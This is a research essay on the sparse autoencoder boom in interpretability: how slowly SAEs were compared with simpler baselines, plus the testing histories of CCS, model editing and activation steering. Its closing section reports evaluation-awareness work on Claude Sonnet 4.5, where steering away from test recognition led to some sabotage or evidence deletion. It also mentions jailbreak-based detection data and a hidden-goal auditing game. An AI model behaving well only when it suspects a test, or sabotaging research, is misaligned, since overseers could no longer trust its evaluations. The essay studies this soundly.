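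Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that poor communication helps in only a small part of that range. For ten researchers who each make 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was under 2 percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The effect is largest when researchers are few, each collects little data, and the methods are nearly equal. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring always found it but took 1,977.

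Alignment in 2023 had few researchers and little informative data, so it may have been in the range where publishing less makes a group more accurate. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the simulations are too simple to show whether any real field is in that range. And people who expect very capable AI within a few years could hardly accept a hundredfold delay for a small gain in accuracy. Rosenstock and colleagues think it's better to have some people keep exploring both options, or to demand more evidence before the group settles on one. Both would suit alignment better than publishing less.

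A field usually has more than two options. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes a model in which research approaches are points on a landscape, each with its own payoff, and scientists learn the landscape's shape only by exploring it. In Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 version, followers prefer approaches that have worked for others, while mavericks avoid approaches already tried. The mavericks made far more progress, and adding a few of them to a population of followers helped the whole group. In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied that these conclusions resulted from errors. They argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the labour. They were also sceptical that learning from others helps much on more complicated landscapes. The model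 is therefore weak support for any particular share of mavericks in alignment.

Whether it helps researchers to follow each other's discoveries may depend on how those discoveries are distributed. Jaffe (2014), in *Social and natural sciences differ in their research strategies*, adapted a simulation of foraging ants to a community of 200 researchers. Letting any number of researchers follow each discovery worked well when knowledge lay in a few large clusters. Small groups of fixed size did better when knowledge was scattered across many small clusters. The best proportion of original researchers was also higher in smaller communities. If SAEs had opened up most of interpretability, as people hoped, a rush of followers would have been useful. However, Jaffe compares the simulation with real science using citation and journal statistics, and many other differences between disciplines could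 explain those statistics.

### Evidence from real and simulated scientists

Data on real scientists gives some support to exploring before concentrating, at least for individuals. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) traced the topics of 20,040 scientists and their "hot streaks", the periods in which each produced their most cited work. Scientists tended to work on unusually varied topics before a hot streak and on unusually few during it. When exploration was followed by focus, a hot streak was 19.2% more likely to begin than in a random baseline. Focus without prior exploration and exploration that didn't lead to focus were both associated with a lower chance than the baseline. The topic scientists settled on tended not to be the most popular of those they had tried.

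These correlations are within individual careers, so they don't show that a field does better when its members spread out first. A scientist may also start to focus because a project is already going well. Still, the correlations are a reason for concern about people who entered alignment through SAEs and never tried anything else.

Fields can also become less diverse because researchers who explore distant topics are more likely to drop out. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate over 40,000 researchers, who chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed each other's work and competed for grants. Distant explorers moved to topics far from their previous work, cautious explorers tried topics close to what they already knew, and the rest stayed with familiar topics. Reviewers accepted 29.8% of the distant explorers' papers, 37.2% of the cautious explorers'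 and 39.2% of those from researchers who stayed with familiar topics. By the tenth year, 41% of the distant explorers were still active, compared with about 53% of each of the other groups.

Populations made up mostly of distant explorers covered more topics at first, but so many of these explorers ran out of money that over ten years their populations were less diverse than populations of cautious explorers. The cautious populations ended with 8.5 more active research directions than populations that mostly stayed put. Jin and colleagues conclude that encouraging exploration works only if explorers can afford to continue. Language models judged every paper and grant, so the exact percentages may not hold for human reviewers. The mechanism is still plausible in alignment, where many junior researchers depend on short grants. A field could crowd onto one method without researchers imitating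 each other, because those who tried other methods ran out of money and left.

A second experiment used AI agents to do actual research. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) ran about ten thousand agents, organised into labs that competed for computing power, and asked them to improve the pretraining of language models without suggesting a technique. The labs read the literature, proposed building models from smaller trained ones instead of training them from scratch, and converged on that method. The human in charge of funding then based each new call for proposals on the labs' earlier papers, so the calls narrowed along with the work.

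The convergence may have been a good thing. One lab reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing power, and other labs received funding to check the claim, though they disagree about it so far. But the agents were probably less independent than their number suggests. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Human alignment researchers are more varied, but they also read much of the same work, and funders could narrow their research in the same way by following up on whatever the last round of papers found.

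### What a few large employers change

In most of these models, researchers act individually, and each is too small to affect the field. But in alignment, a few AI companies employ many of the people with the computing power to test a method at scale. Kitcher considered a similar case, in which the first few people to work on some methods achieve very little, but returns rise quickly once enough people join. The whole community can then get stuck on one method because nobody gains by switching alone. A lab head can get it unstuck by moving a whole group to another method.

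To illustrate Kitcher's second return function, suppose that in the earlier field of 100 people and two methods, a method needs 30 people to reach its full potential and a handful achieve almost nothing. If everyone works on the first method, each person has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switched alone would have about a 0.1% chance, but each member of a team of eight that switched together would have nearly 0.7%. Once the team has switched, others gain by following one at a time until about a third of the field is on the second method, which raises the field's chance of success from 60% to 90%. So a large employer can make a neglected method worth joining by moving a team to it, which a researcher acting alone can't do.

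The same influence can start a cascade. Suppose that in the earlier example Ann leads a well-equipped company team, and everyone knows that her test is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for theirs. Her test is positive, so she joins. If Bob's own test is negative, the chance that the method is useful is still 63%, so he follows her, and so does everyone after him. Everyone's choice now depends on one team's judgement instead of two people's. The first large demonstration of SAEs came from the AI company Anthropic, and a team at Google DeepMind then invested heavily in them. Outsiders had good reason to take both choices seriously, but less reason to treat them, and the choices of the many smaller groups that followed, as independent evidence for the method.

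How much an employer publishes also affects which methods other researchers test. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations by Wu in which a small group of industry scientists reads everyone's results and shares none of its own. That group reaches the truth more often than it would by sharing, because the other researchers have less evidence and keep testing inferior options for longer, and only the secretive group can learn from all the results. Wu and O'Connor recommend requiring companies to share their research and suggest that funders coordinate who works on what. Alignment funders could help with this coordination by asking applicants what work would be left undone if they joined the most popular project.

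Even with good information and willing employers, people don't move between methods as easily as they do in the models. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) discusses the practical difficulty of reassigning scientists and concludes that institutions need to plan training and recruitment well. In a young field, this difficulty means that the method newcomers learn first strongly influences what they work on later. Someone who has spent a year learning to train and interpret SAEs would need months to become equally good at something else, and may reasonably prefer to find another use for SAEs.

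## How fast the sparse autoencoder boom tested its own method

Researchers need to compare a method with the alternatives before they have good reason to drop it. For SAEs, those comparisons came late. *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023, but most of the experiments that changed people's minds appeared between January and March 2025. In the meantime, researchers made SAEs larger and more accurate but did fairly little to test whether SAEs beat simpler tools at any practical task.

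### A year of building

The first demonstration on language models was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023). It came from a group of five who relied on grants, donated computing power and help from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. *Towards Monosemanticity* followed a few weeks later with 25 authors. Both groups found that many dictionary items responded to something a person could name. This was a good reason to look further, but it didn't show that anyone could use the items to do something new.

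Over the next year, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, so the method could at least be used on large commercial models. Anthropic also used a dictionary item for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in its answers. Other researchers redesigned the SAE itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists seven new or revised designs from April to December 2024. One of them, TopK, replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on how many items can be active at once. Three to nine people wrote each of the papers on these designs, and they mostly judged a new design by whether it reconstructed a model's activity more accurately at the same sparsity.

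In its December 2025 retrospective, Google DeepMind's team regrets not having measured this work with proxy tasks. The new designs lowered the reconstruction error, but it was never likely to reach zero, and nobody knew what a smaller error was good for. For example, if a design cut the unexplained share of a model's activity from 30% to 25%, researchers wouldn't know from that alone whether an SAE could now help catch a model deceiving its users.

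### The first comparisons with simpler tools

When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature in February 2025, they knew of three studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they hadn't. In the positive studies, researchers used SAEs to remove a bias from a classifier, to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a language model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns). Each study looked at one example in detail, and some used stronger baselines than others.

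The two early negative studies took only five people to produce, but they didn't come out until September and October 2024, about a year into the boom that followed *Towards Monosemanticity*. In one, two researchers found that SAE features were worse than plain neurons at separating facts about geography. In the other, three researchers found that fixing the values of related SAE features was less effective than existing methods at removing a model's knowledge of bioweapons.

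In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested one of the main reasons for optimism, that SAE items looked interpretable, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers to remove everything the models had learned. For 100 items from each SAE, a language model described what the item responded to, then tried to use the description to pick out the text on which the item was active.

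The scores for the random models were surprisingly close to those for the trained ones, while a control that replaced the input text with noise scored near chance. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on single-layer models in 2023 and found a clear difference. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network largely preserves.

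SAEs did find a difference between trained and random models. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while features from trained models became less tied to specific words in later layers. But the usual scores didn't reflect this difference, so a high score was much weaker evidence than people had assumed. Four people at one university discovered this 15 months after the check on one-layer models.

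*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), also published in January 2025, compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts. It tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text and steer a model into including it. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a free collection that the Google DeepMind team had released in August 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples for less than a cent.

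The detection scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine whether a response includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
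| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, using the item whose label matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the item that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs did badly, but most of the gap in detection came from poor labels on their features. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the same training examples the other methods had, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which is respectable but about what a classifier gets by counting words. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering at all. Linear probes steered even worse than SAEs, so this experiment doesn't show that probes are better at everything. Prompting beat every method that edits a model's internal activity, which is evidence against activation steering in general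 as well as SAEs.

Kantamneni and four colleagues published the broadest test of detection a month later. Two of the five led the project as part of MATS. The team collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. They then tested whether adding SAE-based probes would improve results for a user who tries five ordinary kinds of classifier on each dataset and keeps whichever does best on held-out examples.

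With plenty of clean data, the user would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have dropped slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried training sets with as few as two examples, with only 5% of examples in one class, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

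Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into why an Anthropic team had found a slight advantage for SAEs in October 2024, on a dataset about the misuse of biology. The Anthropic team had taken each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni's team had looked only at the end of the prompt. Using the whole prompt raised the share of datasets on which SAEs won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, through a method suited to them, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

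Their most informative result about the boom came from comparing eight SAE designs, from the original of October 2023 to the newest of December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at detection, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. A year of design work had made little difference on this task, though it may have mattered more on others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that Matryoshka SAEs, the newest of the eight, were much better at separating concepts from each other even though they reconstructed activity slightly less well. If that finding is right, researchers who selected designs by reconstruction error would have rejected one of the more useful improvements.

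### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The experiment most closely associated with the end of the boom came from a team that had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a task that people cared about for reasons other than interpretability, and chose detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. Their March 2025 post has eight authors, three of whom wrote up the detection experiments.

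They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary (dense) linear probe can use every number in a layer, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A sparse probe that uses only a few interpretable features should be less likely to do this.

The team ran the test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, text meant to get a model to comply, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction only to count its words. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution, meaning they came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless instructions absent from the training set.

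The dense probe was nearly perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones. A probe that used a single SAE item couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 items did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained dense probes on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE.

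The dense probe did so well that no other method could have beaten it by a noticeable margin, so the experiment could only show that SAEs were worse or about as good. The team would have found a close result encouraging, but the result wasn't close.

SAEs did help with preparing the data. One of the items that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, which presumably made the dense probe more reliable too, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that similar flaws can be found without SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE item led them to notice that the AI samples more often ended with a full stop, but they later found that an ordinary probe also pointed to punctuation.

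Smith and colleagues were unsure why the SAEs failed. Harmful intent may be too fuzzy to express with a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have lost. Or the SAEs may have missed or muddled the relevant concepts, which better training could perhaps fix. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and the team said this result alone wouldn't have led them to change direction.

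Several kinds of evidence together persuaded the team. Other groups had found similar failures in detection, steering and removing knowledge. SAEs also had known defects, such as feature absorption, in which a specific item takes over some of the cases that a more general item should cover. The few clear successes were mostly on simple or contrived tasks. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. It therefore cut back its research on improving SAEs and moved to other topics, such as models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive.

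### Whether these were the right tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove biases from classifiers, argues that the harmful-intent experiment didn't test the main claims for SAEs, which were that they represent concepts crisply and that their dictionaries are complete. Even if an SAE did both perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of its dictionary items might be no better on unfamiliar prompts, because that depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Marks never saw strong reasons to believe this hypothesis, and thinks its failure counts against interpretability more broadly. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let a person read the descriptions of the items and decide which ones the classifier may use.

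Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that a model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the data labellers' concept. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels. This reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Nanda replied that the decision was based on many results, and that the gap still counted against SAEs. Either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAEs failed to find it, and in both cases SAEs are less useful for an important task. This is a good reason to invest less in SAEs. But Marks seems right that the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real concepts, which was the original scientific question.

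Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper published at a 2026 machine learning conference, offer a way to reconcile the mixed results. They argue that SAEs are strong at discovering unknown concepts but weak at acting on known ones. Detection, steering and the removal of knowledge all start from a known concept. SAEs can be expected to lose on these tasks because their reconstructions contain less information than the original activity, which a probe can use directly.

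Their best example of discovery is a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the items that predicted a headline's engagement, and turned the descriptions of those items into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable item matters less here than in detection, because the researcher can check each hypothesis against the headlines without using the SAE again.

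Anthropic researchers also used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. When the model had finished a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, and further experiments confirmed that the model was planning the end of the second line. Researchers would have had trouble finding this planning if they had needed to name the concept in advance.

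Peng and colleagues distinguished known from unknown concepts after seeing the results, so the distinction needs testing on new cases. The usefulness of SAEs for discovery also needs to be compared with baselines. In an auditing game that Marks helped to run, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to uncover it. SAEs helped, but the participants also had the model's training data, and Marks later considered semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning, a good baseline for the same task. A researcher who co-wrote the Google DeepMind post said in the same discussion that SAEs now look more like clustering, a standard way to explore data, than a way to find a model's true concepts. The researcher wasn't sure that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model.

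By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had reached a similar position. In its retrospective, the team calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery that, for example, revealed how a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset instead. It doubts that it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without proxy tasks.

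### Tests after the boom

Some of the most basic tests came only in 2026. That February, Korznikov and colleagues published their artificial-data experiment, which tested whether SAEs recover the right features when a researcher knows what they are, a question Marks thought the detection experiments had missed. They mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

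Their headline figure of 9% depends on the SAE design and the data. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. But in the realistic version all four designs explained 71% of the variation in the data, so reconstruction, the measure that guided most design work in 2024, couldn't distinguish the design that found 43% of the features from those that found 7% to 9%.

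Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while forcing some parts to stay at or near random values. One version, which kept each dictionary direction close to a random starting point, nearly matched normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly beat them at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The constraint was fairly loose, though, since it allowed 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. When the directions were completely random, detection held up, but the best editing scores fell to about 0.6 and one design's explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Training the directions therefore does help, even though several of the standard scores barely change. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

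*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, which had become the standard way to compare designs. Under some settings, two of the measures got worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin also trained four similar SAEs in three rounds, with different random starting points, and on many of the measures a different SAE scored best in each round. Some of the improvements researchers reported on such measures may therefore have been noise. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that one could not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

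Some later evidence was more favourable to SAEs. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) returned to the AxBench steering task with a better way to select and label dictionary items, and their SAEs scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This is a large improvement on the original results, in which SAEs scored 0.165 and LoRA 0.615. It suggests that some people gave up on SAE steering too early. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and the new selection method needs labelled examples, when part of the appeal of SAEs was that they were supposed to work without them.

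*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE can function well without reproducible features. If two equally good SAEs learn different features from the same model, at least one set can't be the complete list of concepts people had hoped for.

### How many people the answer took

The experiments that did most to settle the practical question were small.

| Date | Experiment | Authors | SAEs used |
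|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Models with random weights (Heap and colleagues) | 4 | Their own |
| January 2025 | Steering and detection (Wu and colleagues) | 8 | Gemma Scope |
| February 2025 | 113 detection datasets (Kantamneni and colleagues) | 5 | Mostly Gemma Scope |
| March 2025 | Harmful intent (Smith and colleagues) | 8 | Gemma Scope, partly fine-tuned |
| February 2026 | Artificial data and random parts (Korznikov and colleagues) | 6 | Their own |
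| May 2026 | Audit of SAE measures (Chanin) | 1 | Gemma Scope and their own |

The four experiments from early 2025 had 23 different authors, counting only once the two people who worked on both the February and March experiments. *Towards Monosemanticity* had more authors than that. If each person spent four months on the work, which is a guess and probably too high for the senior authors, the experiments took about 8 person-years. The boom involved an estimated hundred or so people, who would do that much work in a month. Even if that estimate is two or three times too high, the decisive tests were a small part of the total effort.

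The best argument that the boom was necessary is that three of these four experiments used Gemma Scope. A failure with crude SAEs in early 2024 would have persuaded few people, since supporters could reasonably have replied that the method was immature. By early 2025 that reply was much weaker, because the tests used some of the best SAEs available. But ten authors at one company built Gemma Scope. The argument therefore supports having one well-funded team build good SAEs, but doesn't explain why dozens of others needed to work on them at the same time.

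An early test would probably also have given roughly the right answer, since the original 2023 SAE design wasn't significantly worse at detection than its successors. Nobody could have known that in 2023, so it would be unfair to expect researchers to have completely trusted a negative result. But the test would still have shown how far SAEs were behind the baselines, and given researchers something better than reconstruction error to improve.

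Having several groups did help. The Google DeepMind team changed course because independent experiments on different tasks supported the same conclusion, and no single group could have provided that evidence. A larger field also makes it more likely that someone thinks of the right experiment. The boom probably helped produce the 113-dataset study, whose two lead authors worked on it in a MATS group that Nanda led. But this argument supports perhaps five or ten small groups working on different tests much better than it supports a hundred people, many of whom were improving the same few scores.

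The delay is harder to excuse for tests that didn't need Gemma Scope. Researchers had tried SAEs on artificial data since 2022, but typically with about twice as many features as dimensions, which made the problem much easier than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many features as dimensions. In their experiments on real models, each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. Their study came out 28 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the computing required doesn't explain the delay.

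The baselines weren't new either. A participant in the discussion with Marks recalled a 2023 MATS project that compared simple ways of finding a concept in a model's activity. Subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from the average for another worked very well for both detecting the concept and steering the model. The project didn't include SAEs because they were only just emerging, although one of the researchers developing them was at MATS that year. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published a large comparison of SAEs and subtraction, and subtraction did better on both tasks.

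## How long other alignment methods took to be confirmed or ruled out

The first small comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods came out 11 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the broader ones after 15 to 17 months. Other alignment methods give some idea of whether that was slow. The table shows the number of months from a method's first public demonstration to the first serious test of the claim that made it attractive, meaning a study whose main purpose was to check that claim against a baseline or control.

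| Method | First demonstration | First serious test | Months | Authors of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 | 6 | Original argument ruled out |
| Locating facts in order to edit them | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 | 4 | Locating ruled out as a guide to editing; editing works for single facts |
| Activation steering | August 2023 | July 2024 | 11 | 7 | Confirmed for a narrower use |
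| RLHF | June 2017 | September 2020 | 39 | 9 | Confirmed for a narrower use |
| Debate between models | May 2018 | February 2024 | 69 | 10 | Undecided |

Some of these counts depend on what we choose to include. For example, Turner and colleagues credit earlier researchers with extracting steering vectors from a language model in 2022, and starting the count there would add over a year.

### Claims that the tests ruled out

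Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find a model's knowledge because they thought few other features of its activity would satisfy the training objective. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if the number is odd. The two probabilities always sum to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the objective are zero, which is the best possible score.

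The proof doesn't show that training would ever find such a probe, so the team also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and from many random starting points CCS learned to identify the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. When the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half the CCS probes still learned her views on the questions they applied to. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's view several times to get a similarly clear result.

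Twelve months probably overstates the delay. Farquhar and colleagues cite Emmons, who pointed out in May 2023 that principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, was 97–98% as effective as CCS on the same pairs of answers. Emmons took this figure from the original paper's experiments, so a close reader could have noticed in December 2022 that the consistency objective might be adding very little.

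Later researchers tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after CCS's preprocessing. The repair reduces the influence of distracting features but doesn't separate what a model knows from what it thinks a character like Alice would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect that problem to affect future methods of this kind. Learning what a model knows without labels is still an open problem, but the original reason for thinking CCS could do it no longer holds.

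The research on editing facts had a less clear-cut result, because the editing method worked but the rationale for it failed. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wanted to find where a language model stores a fact and change it there. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which the answer is "Seattle", and added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it lost the answer. They then reran the noisy prompt many times, restoring the original activity at a different place in the network each time. If this brought the answer back, the activity there presumably carried the fact. This procedure, called causal tracing, pointed to activity in the middle layers as the model processed the end of the subject's name.

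Their editing method, ROME, treats the weights W of one of these layers as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which represents the information the model retrieves about it. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME computes the key for the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris". It then changes the weights so that they turn that key into that value while disturbing the layer's other memories as little as possible.

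*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing a fact works best in the layers where tracing suggests it is stored, and found little evidence that it does. The test used 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the strength of the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was about zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. This produced a relationship, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

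It took much longer to find out whether editing was a good way to update a model. Meng and colleagues had presented ROME as a tool for understanding models and not for large-scale practical use, but many researchers developed such methods to correct models' mistakes. In February 2025, three years after ROME, *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods the way researchers normally test question answering. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual editing evaluations. Those evaluations had fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it wrote and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, which hid many errors. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time on one model, slightly less often than a form of ordinary fine-tuning (61.1%). After 1,000 edits in a row, the average across methods fell to about 10%.

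Later evidence has mostly been less favorable to editing. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared editing with a simple form of retrieval, which stores new facts outside the model and looks them up when needed. Retrieval did better than every parameter-editing method in every condition they tested, and the edits damaged the models' other abilities. They think the damage occurs because a model's activity barely varies in some directions, so even a small edit can be large compared to the normal signal there. In *ALOE* (2026), ROME lost almost all its effect on a standard benchmark during long runs of edits to two Llama models.

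Researchers didn't abandon the approach, however. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) lists locating and then editing among the field's mainstream approaches, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) cites a series of attempts to make it work on complex reasoning, though the results are still unsatisfactory. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to a different type of language model, in which the same early-to-middle layers matter for recalling facts. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since a layer can help to recall a fact without being the best place to change it. The test by Hase and colleagues took 11 months and four people, but much of the field carried on as before. If a test is worth only as much as the decisions it improves, this one was probably worth less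 than its speed suggests.

### Methods that work for a narrower purpose

Early studies of activation steering mostly reported its average effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured its effect on each question in 40 multiple-choice datasets, by tracking how much the model's preference for the target answer changed as they increased the vector's strength. In several datasets, the vector made the model less likely to prefer the target answer on almost half the questions. How well steering worked also depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was a "Yes" or a "No", even though the team had balanced these labels when making the vectors. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked on altered ones, but less well.

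It took 17 months before Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and found that prompting worked better. In an earlier toxicity test by Turner and colleagues, steering had done better. The older model OPT scored 0.134 when left alone, 0.112 with steering and 0.200 with prompting, where lower is better. But unlike the models in the later comparison, OPT had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting had probably become much more effective in the meantime, partly because of RLHF. A method can therefore be useful when researchers invent it but lose its advantage before anyone runs the comparison.

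Researchers have since used steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 artificial scenarios with an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did nothing unethical in any of them, but in more than 80% it mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated (Fortune, 2025).

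Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure this effect. The researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were steering vectors made from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Steering the model away from each vector made it mention being tested less often, and in some cases made it misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, while most vectors gave between 0 and 5%. Steering with ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour.

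The result of roughly 8% isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it didn't suspect a test. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without making the text incoherent. With only 100 scenarios, 8 cases of misbehaviour are also compatible with an underlying rate from about 4% to 15%. The effect varied between kinds of scenario. Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes.

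Without steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic therefore concluded that Sonnet 4.5 really was better behaved, and that its awareness of tests explained only part of the improvement. This seems the most reasonable reading, though the experiment doesn't fully prove it. The vectors might have mixed the idea of a test with ethical ideas, in which case suppressing them would weaken both. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning so that it took whatever actions were available, although the random features make this less likely.

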